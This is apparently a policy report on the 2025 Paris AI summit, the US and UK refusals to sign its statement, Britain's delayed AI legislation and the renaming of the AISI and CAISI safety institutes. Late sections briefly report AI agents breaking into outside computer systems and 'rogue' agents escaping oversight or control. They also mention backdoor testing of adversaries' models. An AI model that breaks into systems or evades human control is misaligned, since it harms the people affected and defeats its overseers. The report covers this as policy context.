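Free-market and business groups welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of the precautionary principle, under which a developer may have to show that a technology is safe before using it. The institute prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people build what they like until someone shows that it causes harm. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety.

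The weakest part of Vance's argument is its choice of examples. The Digital Services Act is mainly about online content and the GDPR is about personal data. Neither was written to stop a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon, so what they cost small firms tells us little about the cost of testing a frontier model. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replied that some safety rules are less onerous than Vance implied. Rules can also exempt small firms. The binding rules that Labour promised in Britain in 2024 were for the companies developing the most powerful models, which leaves out most of the "startups and the grad students" Vance wanted to protect. Those rules could still burden a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier, so his point about incumbents would still hold, but less strongly.

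Brundage shared the worry about regulatory capture, which is reasonable. Anthropic, for example, makes frontier models and asked for transparency rules that week. But a company's motive for wanting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good, and large companies don't all want the same thing. When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI governance later in 2025, Meta urged other countries to follow the American action plan, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. By Vance's test, governments should be as suspicious of an incumbent that asks for light rules as of one that asks for safety rules.

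Emmanuel Macron disputed the need to choose between safety and opportunity. In his closing address he agreed that Europe should cut red tape, but said some regulation was necessary because people would otherwise reject AI as unreliable. Hallam reported that Vance missed the reply because he had left after his own speech.

Vance's arguments, even if all correct, do not show that the United States should have refused to sign the Paris Statement. The statement imposes no regulations, and he could have quoted what it says about innovation, market concentration and jobs to support his own position.

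### What the United States is supposed to have objected to

The explanations come from sources of very different quality. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the text's emphasis on multilateralism (working through international bodies such as the UN) and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, but did not say who had reported this. PYMNTS cited a source close to the summit's organisers as saying the refusal was expected because the Americans resisted strict regulation. RUSI relayed The Times's account of what Washington had demanded. Tasioulas and colleagues drew their explanation from the speech and presented it as an inference.

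| Supposed objection | Where it comes from | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive regulation | Vance, on the record | Certain as his opinion, but he was talking about EU law |
| Ideological bias in AI | Vance and Order 14179 | Certain as official policy, but neither connects it to the Paris Statement |
| Authoritarian partners | Vance, on the record | Certain as his opinion, but he did not mention that China had endorsed the text |
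| Multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity, environment | CSIS | Second-hand, with no source named |
| The UN, environmental impact, existential risk | The Times, through RUSI | Second-hand press report of American demands |
| Strict regulation | PYMNTS | One unnamed person on the organisers' side |

The official statements are well sourced but don't discuss the declaration's text, and the explanations that do are poorly sourced. Reporters often filled this gap by placing the refusal next to Vance's speech. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) even called the text a safety declaration in its headline, although safety was one of the smallest subjects in the text. A reader could easily have concluded that Vance had turned down a set of AI safety rules.

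The reported objections fit the declaration's wording. Its title includes both "inclusive" and "sustainable". In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments promised progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, an "inclusive approach" to AI, and policy standards in line with "international frameworks". They also wanted to reinforce "the diversity of the AI ecosystem". That phrase seems to mean a variety of developers and systems, not the diversity programmes that Trump opposed at home, but an official searching for unwelcome words would have found it. Worldcrunch described the wording as "out of step with the Trump administration's vocabulary", though its commentator thought the deeper problem was a clash of worldviews. The match between the objections and the text makes the reports believable, but a commentator with no inside knowledge could have guessed the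 same list from the text.

The declarations that the United States did endorse are somewhat better evidence. Nine months before Paris, Biden's government endorsed the Seoul Declaration, in which inclusivity ranked equally with safety and innovation. A year after Paris, Trump's government endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, in which the word "sustainable" no longer appears. This suggests that the change of president made at least some of the Paris wording unacceptable, although it doesn't show which words.

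China's endorsement probably explains less of the US decision. PYMNTS reported that the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered cooperation on AI security at the summit and spoke of "a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Beijing's diplomatic slogans. Vance would have been in an awkward position if he had warned against authoritarian partners and then endorsed a declaration alongside China. But the United States had done so at Bletchley, and if China's presence in Paris had been the reason, Vance could have objected to it openly.

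### A single refusal or a policy

The United States became less cooperative at the UN after the new administration had its own policy and staff in place. If the administration had refused to sign in Paris only because it was new and unwilling to adopt a text that others had nearly finished, it should have become more cooperative.

Governments had backed the UN's Global Dialogue in the Paris Statement. CSIS reported that the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part. American officials also stated their opposition at the UN Security Council. Most other countries repeated their positions from earlier talks, but CSIS called the American statement a "sharper break" and compared it with the refusal to sign in Paris.

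The best support for the report that multilateralism was among the American objections is that the administration later openly opposed in New York part of what it had declined to endorse in Paris. Michael Kratsios was still complaining about the Global Dialogue when he spoke in New Delhi a year after the Paris summit. This doesn't prove what officials were thinking in February 2025, since they may have formed their view of the UN afterwards, but it makes a coincidence much less likely.

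The administration kept to the same message at home. In a speech on 18 March 2025, Vance conceded that "there are risks" in AI but said the country had to be "leaning into the AI future with optimism and hope", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. The action plan that Trump had ordered in January came out in July. Vance had told the Paris summit that the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". In his December order, published by the White House, Trump still described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry", much as Vance had warned in Paris that restrictions would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology.

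The policy did not rule out every international agreement on AI. In Paris, Vance said the United States did not want to "go it alone" and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would help companies create AI instead of strangling it. The text the administration endorsed in New Delhi a year later was consistent with that position, because nearly everything in it was voluntary.

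## Why the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris

The British government, unlike the American one, gave a reason for refusing to endorse the Paris Statement. Ministers said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, and they repeated this in nearly the same words five months later. The complaint about security was fair. But in February 2026 Labour ministers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less about the dangers of AI, so weak wording on security alone can't explain Britain's refusal in Paris.

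### The official reason

Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to Paris instead of going himself. On 10 February, the day before the summit closed, Kyle told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations" and "engaging fully with the French", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. At that point ministers had not publicly ruled out signing.

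The British government explained its decision in stages the next day. Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, an early version of a Guardian report, noted that neither government had immediately given its reasons. Starmer's spokesperson said only that Britain signed up to initiatives that were in its national interest. By late afternoon, a Downing Street spokesman had said that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), and had added the two complaints about governance and national security. The delay of a few hours proves little, since press officers often wait for an agreed wording.

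Ministers then kept to that wording. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer in the House of Lords on 26 February, Vallance (2025) repeated both complaints. He did not say whether the government would suggest amendments to the declaration, which the questioner had also asked. On 24 July Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, used almost the same sentence in a letter to Lord Effingham, who had asked about the refusal in the Lords.

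This consistency shows that the government had settled on a line, but the three speakers repeated the same sentence, so their statements count as only one piece of evidence about its reasons. None of them named an unclear passage or a question about national security that the text should have answered. Downing Street had first put "opportunity" ahead of security, but Vallance and Twycross left that word out and gave only governance and national security as reasons.

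The Paris Statement was the only document Britain refused to sign at the summit, and Vallance and Twycross both wrote that the government "agreed with much" of it. Britain signed two other texts, one for France's coalition for sustainable AI and one on cybersecurity, according to the Irish Examiner. It evidently did not object to the summit itself or to sustainability, which the Americans reportedly did not want in the Paris Statement.

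### Whether the text was weak on security

The Paris Statement was weaker on national security than the texts Britain had endorsed before. It dropped the earlier language on cybersecurity and biological weapons and covered only civil uses of AI.

Even some people who wanted Britain to sign agreed that the statement was weaker than those from earlier summits. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, criticised the refusal but also told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits".

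The complaint about governance is harder to defend. The Bletchley and Seoul texts also gave governments no firm duties, while the Paris Statement backed two specific projects, the UN's Global Dialogue and its scientific panel. If "practical clarity" means knowing who will do what, the Paris text was hardly vaguer than the ones Britain had helped to write. Ministers may have disliked giving the work to the UN, or thought the UN's work would duplicate the summits, but they didn't give either reason.

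The stated reason fits the direction of British policy that month. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so ministers plainly preferred the word "security". It is narrower than "safety" and covers the misuse of AI better than the loss of human control. Both risks had worried governments at Bletchley, but the Paris Statement neglected them.

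A year later, the United Kingdom and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, even though its phrase about "security aspects" was vague. British ministers would probably have declined again if they had applied the standard they announced in Paris.

### Alignment with Washington

Downing Street denied any connection with the American refusal. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to LBC. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* reports that when Sky News asked whether Britain had sided with the new administration, the communities minister Alex Norris said, "That's not how we make decisions." Starmer's spokesperson went further, saying officials were "not aware of the US reasons or position".

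That last claim is hard to believe. British officials were negotiating over the same text as their closest ally, and they are unlikely to have known nothing about its position. The American objections were also already public when Kyle told Politico that the United States was an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely", as City AM reported. The spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had not formally explained its position.

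An unnamed Labour MP's comments suggest why Britain might follow the United States without being told to. In The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025), the MP said Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of the US" and that American companies might stop working with AISI if they thought Britain was too restrictive. They were free to do so because the testing was voluntary. This was one MP's opinion, and the newspaper did not say whether the MP was a backbencher or a minister. A government source told the same reporters that Britain was not trying to curry favour.

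The best evidence of American influence concerns a different decision, the delay of a promised AI bill. On 24 February 2025, less than two weeks after the summit, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* reported that ministers had put off the bill while they sought to align with the Trump administration. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly from American technology firms. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* attributed the story to The Guardian's anonymous sources, so all three articles probably rely on the same few people. If those people were right, ministers were willing to delay a law for the sake of relations with Washington, and not signing a nonbinding text would have been a much smaller concession.

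Vance had warned in his Paris speech against "tightening the screws" on American companies. The Law Gazette expected British ministers to take note, since Starmer had promised a "distinctively British approach" to AI regulation the month before.

The American and British governments raised different public objections. The Americans reportedly wanted less in the text about the UN and the environment, and no mention of existential risk. The British asked for clearer global governance and more on security, and they joined the sustainability coalition the same day they declined to sign. This suggests that they were not just trying to please Washington, though they may have joined the coalition to soften the blow to France.

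### The growth agenda

In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, the University of Manchester researchers Critch and Luke trace the refusal to Labour's "number one mission", economic growth, and reject the idea that Trump's return caused it. Kyle had commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. The plan presented AI as the government's "single biggest lever" for its main goals and proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030. It also warned Britain to keep its advantage "relative to other more regulated jurisdictions". Around the same time, the government promised to remove regulatory barriers to growth and replaced the chair of the competition regulator with someone it considered more favourable to business.

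Some of the British government's caution about regulating AI companies began before Trump won the American election in November 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes how Labour opened a Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024 to help companies bring products to market faster. Kyle had demanded binding rules while in opposition. As a minister, he said that some technology companies were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and he called for "humility" and "statecraft" in dealing with them.

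A desire for growth explains Britain's lack of an AI law better than its refusal to sign the Paris Statement. Critch and Luke treat the statement as a call for regulation, although it places no duty on any company. A government could want data centres as much as Britain did and still sign. France endorsed its own text while courting investors at the same summit, with no sign that the investors minded, and India, Japan and Canada endorsed it too.

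Britain's hopes for foreign investment strengthen this explanation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing overseas investment, especially American, may have held Labour back from regulating. A government with that fear would have reason to avoid annoying Washington even if nobody there had asked for anything. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit organisation, wondered in Computer Weekly whether Britain objected to any part of the text or simply wanted to stay "on the good side of Trump and US investors". Downing Street's denial could then be literally true, because ministers would have been thinking about British interests, which would have included not standing apart from the United States.

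The order of events helps a little in choosing between the explanations. Labour's growth agenda was months old by February 2025. France had all but finished the text by 30 January, so British negotiators presumably knew how little it contained on national security. Neither had led ministers to walk away by 10 February, when Kyle was still negotiating. The American position was newer, so it is the most likely of these to have been decisive. It is also possible that Britain asked France for changes and gave up when it got none, but nobody has published the negotiating record that would settle this.

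Britain would probably have endorsed much the same text if the United States had. Ministers agreed with most of it, endorsing it created no legal obligations, and refusing alone would have meant snubbing France for little gain. The text's weakness on security gave them a respectable reason to refuse, and their concern about it may well have been sincere.

### Credibility

Critics focused on Britain's reputation. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. Marcus told The Guardian that the refusal went against "the vital global governance that AI needs".

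Full Fact, which works on misinformation, had a particular interest in this text because the integrity of information was the one risk that governments had promised in Paris to keep addressing. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons or loss of control would have lost much less by Britain's absence. The charge about credibility is also hard to test. Britain had earned its reputation largely through the Bletchley summit and AISI, and declining a text that omitted safety institutes did not undo either. But a country that asks others to endorse its declarations weakens its case when it doesn't sign theirs and won't say what would have made the text acceptable.

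Downing Street was not worried about offending France. LBC reported that a spokesman, asked about this, said Britain had always seen the need to build safety into AI from the start. Vallance told the Lords that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits, and it took an active part in one a year later.

Others thought the argument over signing was about the wrong thing. Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that he had attended many government events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words". He cared more about events that produced institutions and money, and he thought Paris had done so through the sustainability coalition and the public-interest AI foundation. By that measure, Britain's refusal mattered little. Full Fact also wanted "bolder government action" at home and an end to a "patchwork of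 policies" that left decisions to technology companies.

### The law that did not come

Britain's endorsements have never tracked its plans to legislate. Sunak's government hosted the Bletchley summit but opposed quick regulation. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Kyle, then in opposition, called him an "inaction man". According to Ritchie and colleagues, by February 2024 the Conservatives accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but thought existing arrangements were sufficient for the time being.

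Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said they would "establish the appropriate legislation" for such companies. Ritchie and colleagues note that this was not a full commitment to a bill in that session. When Britain declined to endorse the Paris Statement, it was still formally committed to a much stricter policy than anything in the text.

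The planned bill was narrow. It would have required companies to submit large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to AISI for testing, according to City AM. This would have made the voluntary testing that companies had agreed to at Bletchley a legal requirement, and no other British proposal came as close to making a summit commitment binding. Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 but postponed it until at least the summer of 2025.

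Legislation was then delayed again. According to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*, a minor source, Kyle now preferred a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, after artists protested about AI companies' use of their work, and it was unlikely to appear before May 2026. Twycross did confirm in July 2025 that legislation remained the government's "ambition", adding that any law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security".

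By June 2026 ministers were defending the absence of such a law. A member of the Lords asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and whether it was time for binding international obligations. Britain had signed the treaty nearly two years earlier, but this had not yet changed British law. According to Hansard's official record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister gave no date for ratification. She replied that the convention let countries choose how to apply it, and that British regulation was largely "sector-based", meaning that existing regulators each deal with AI in their own field.

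Pressure grew that autumn after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an event at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports Narayan's argument that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but that is not a ban on developing models. Copyright law also does little about models that companies train abroad. Getty Images had to drop its claim over how Stability AI trained its image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

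Narayan soon sounded more willing to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and to prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Two commentators disagree about how far it reaches:

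- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, claims that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.
- Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

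Both are opinion pieces. Smith opposes the clause, and Miller works at a company that monitors AI agents and wants stricter rules. Even on Smith's reading, the duties would come from a law about protecting essential services from cyber attacks and would not amount to the general regime for frontier developers that Labour had promised.

The promised law still had no date in early December 2026. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked for comprehensive AI legislation in September, and on 20 November the government replied by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, told a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hoped to secure them through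 the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. He also accepted that the cyber bill did not fully deal with the problems AI raises. That bill was not yet law either. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, 10 Downing Street was still promising to pass it.

Burnham's plan, much like the one Twycross described in 2025, puts an international agreement before domestic legislation. But the governments at Bletchley left each country to regulate as it saw fit. If Britain waits for an agreement before it legislates, and the agreement also leaves legislation to each country, neither Britain nor the agreement will impose a duty on developers.

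One argument for waiting to legislate is that if Britain alone imposed strict rules, companies might release their models there later. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. He cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain had these delays without a frontier AI law, so postponing one has not prevented them.

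## What changed when the safety institutes were renamed

Britain and the United States both kept testing frontier AI models after they removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed AISI in February 2025, and the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The clearest loss in Britain was planned work on bias. US testing expanded to more companies, but in 2026 the administration removed a director after four days and stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

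The institutes are a useful check on the declarations, because an institute has a budget, staff and models to test.

### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended without a British endorsement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, partly on ways to stop abusers making sexual images of children with AI. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of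 Defence.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired AISI since it began, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

On the same day, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expected of such a body. He cited no poll or other evidence. His department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

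It's odd that ministers ruled out work on freedom of speech, since it was not among the areas AISI had planned to test. But bias and censorship were two of JD Vance's main complaints in Paris that week. Kyle may have wanted to reassure Washington, or to keep a technical body out of a political argument.

### What happened to the original remit

Readers can check Kyle's claim of continuity against *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the plan that Rishi Sunak's government gave Parliament in November 2023. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle later led, expected AISI's early tests to cover four areas.

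| Area in the 2023 plan | What ministers said about it in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion and disinformation | Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and fraud and child sexual abuse joined them; no mention of persuasion or disinformation campaigns |
| Effects on society, including bias, discrimination, privacy and psychological harm | AISI would not focus on bias; no mention of privacy or psychological harm |
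| Safeguards, and how attackers get round them | No specific mention |
| Loss of human control | Not in the press release; Kyle raised it in his letter and his statement |

The second row contradicts Kyle most directly. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had promised that AISI would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Bias was therefore part of AISI's job when it opened. Ministers did narrow what AISI was supposed to do, though Kyle and Hogarth may still have been right about how its researchers spent most of their time, since the announcement described only what was planned.

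Kyle gave loss of control more attention than the press release suggested. In both of his messages to Parliament, he cited Yoshua Bengio's scientific report for the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the government must not ignore this. He treated it as a future risk and put it near the end, but he still wrote more about it than the governments in Paris had two weeks earlier.

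The renaming also changed the meaning of "security". In 2023 officials defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt or steal them. They defined AI safety more broadly, as understanding and preventing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and put both within AISI's scope. Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to attack it or commit crimes. An accident caused by a badly designed model is a safety problem under the 2023 definition but fits awkwardly under Kyle's definition of security.

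In practice AISI did not apply the word "security" quite so strictly. After the renaming it ran a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000 each, enough for at least 25 projects. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the subjects included preventing misuse and also protecting critical systems from failure, which can happen without an attack.

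The defence partnership may not have been new either. The 2023 plan already said AISI would draw on experts from the defence and national security community. Kyle's letter said in the present tense that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory, while the press release described a future partnership. He said the purpose of the collaboration was to assess the "dual-use" scientific capabilities of advanced AI, meaning those that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This is testing for danger, and DSIT had given a good reason to do it inside government, which is that the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

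### AISI's money and people

AISI's planned budget changed little after the renaming. In its October 2025 research plans, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". This was a cut of about 9 per cent before inflation, while the department expected its total research budget to grow in real terms. The £240 million total for the last four years matched the figure in *Spending Review*, Civil Service World's report on the government's June 2025 settlement.

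The Conservatives had also planned a level budget. In 2023 they promised to maintain AISI's 2024/25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided that it still needed the money. Labour kept funding the institute but did not make it a priority.

That changed in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. The government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This equals two years of AISI's planned budget, so spreading it evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30 would give the institute two-thirds more each year than planned. The increase came 20 months after the renaming, which is unlikely to have caused it and clearly didn't prevent it.

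In the same Budget, the government gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. Loss of control had not appeared in the press release about AISI's new focus, but the government was now funding work on it as a security issue.

The evidence on staff is less complete. Soon after Bletchley, the AI Safety Institute reported having "two dozen researchers". By July 2026 it had more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That comparison doesn't show how much AISI had grown or which teams had gained people.

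The British institute's leadership had moved closer to both the prime minister and the intelligence services. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. The appointment fits the institute's narrower remit, because a background in intelligence is more obviously useful for testing for cyberattack and weapons risks than for studying how chatbots affect their users.

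### Access to models in Britain

Access was AISI's weak point in 2024, but it was much stronger by the summer of 2026. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered. System cards are reports in which developers describe what a model can do and how they tested it.

This is good evidence that AISI's technical work survived, because the companies had no legal duty to give the institute access or to credit it. But the evidence mostly covers work on vulnerabilities, and developers write their own system cards, so they decide how many of the institute's findings the public sees.

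Kyle also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed". An open model is one whose maker lets others download and run it. The 2023 plan had already included open-source systems, but the emphasis on a model's country of origin was newer. In his statement, Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, then said Britain had to examine all models regardless of where they were made. He named no country, but DeepSeek's release had come only a month earlier.

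The tests still had no legal force, because Labour's promised bill had not appeared. AISI was never a regulator, and officials wrote in 2023 that it would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for deciding whether a company released one.

### From safety to standards in Washington

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was far more hostile than Kyle to what the old name stood for. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued on 3 June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no examples. Companies had cooperated with the institute voluntarily under Joe Biden, so it is hard to see which of its standards had limited anyone.

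The tasks Lutnick gave CAISI were less dramatic. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for national security risks, and help industry write voluntary standards. It would also look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and compare those systems with American ones. CAISI would stay inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards.

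The plans for CAISI show the administration's priorities. Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list was not exhaustive, but a researcher worried about systems escaping human control would first have had to show that the risk was demonstrable. CAISI was also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, an unusual job for a body that tests models. In Paris, Vance had made much the same case against such regulation.

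Observers disagreed over whether the name mattered. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called the body's main role "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. A month later, *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. These views are compatible, because Lutnick had kept the testing but changed its intended purpose.

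In May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advise on measurement. It became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of its six new task groups will still study "bias and limitations of generative tools", and another will study risks and impacts. NIST had published so little about the old consortium's meetings or results that outsiders could not easily tell whether anything had been lost in the reorganisation.

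### What CAISI tests and publishes

CAISI's access to models grew under its new name. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, had renegotiated their terms to match Donald Trump's AI action plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out that all five major American developers were now taking part.

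By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick had spoken only of leading unclassified evaluations. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI was also developing standards for AI agents and methods for evaluating systems while keeping data confidential.

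Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website that same month, without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress asked why. CAISI had not resumed publication by 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

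One piece of CAISI's work did come out in the meantime. On 28 October, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with CAISI under a February 2025 agreement. The questions cover ordinary-looking chemistry that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 frontier models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and that the best model got about 67 per cent right.

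More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. CAISI had chosen chemistry as the subject, so even after renaming the institute, the US government was still studying a danger that ministers had named in Seoul.

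CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its research. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Tom's Hardware reported that he had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, and that officials disliked his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation and named Raman, who ran the office that oversaw CAISI, as acting director.

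CAISI was also small. It received $10 million a year from Congress, and a loan from a government technology fund raised its budget to about $15 million in 2026. AISI had almost six times as much, although most of the companies whose models both institutes test are American. OpenAI and Anthropic listed no vulnerabilities found by CAISI in the system cards that credited AISI. CAISI may have shared findings with the companies privately, but the difference is striking given its very good access and, as Transformer noted, some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

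Testing did not give CAISI much influence either. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both in the summer of 2026. Transformer concluded that the results had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over.

By October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, which quoted a White House official as its source. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In both accounts, control was moving towards the president's staff.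 Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped the move would bring CAISI more attention and money.

That autumn the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order very probably explains the new name, which had no obvious connection to any change in the body's testing.

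### The international network

In November 2024, the research network that governments had planned at Bletchley and Seoul became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members included the United States and the United Kingdom. That month, Singapore and the United Kingdom agreed to work together on research and safety testing.

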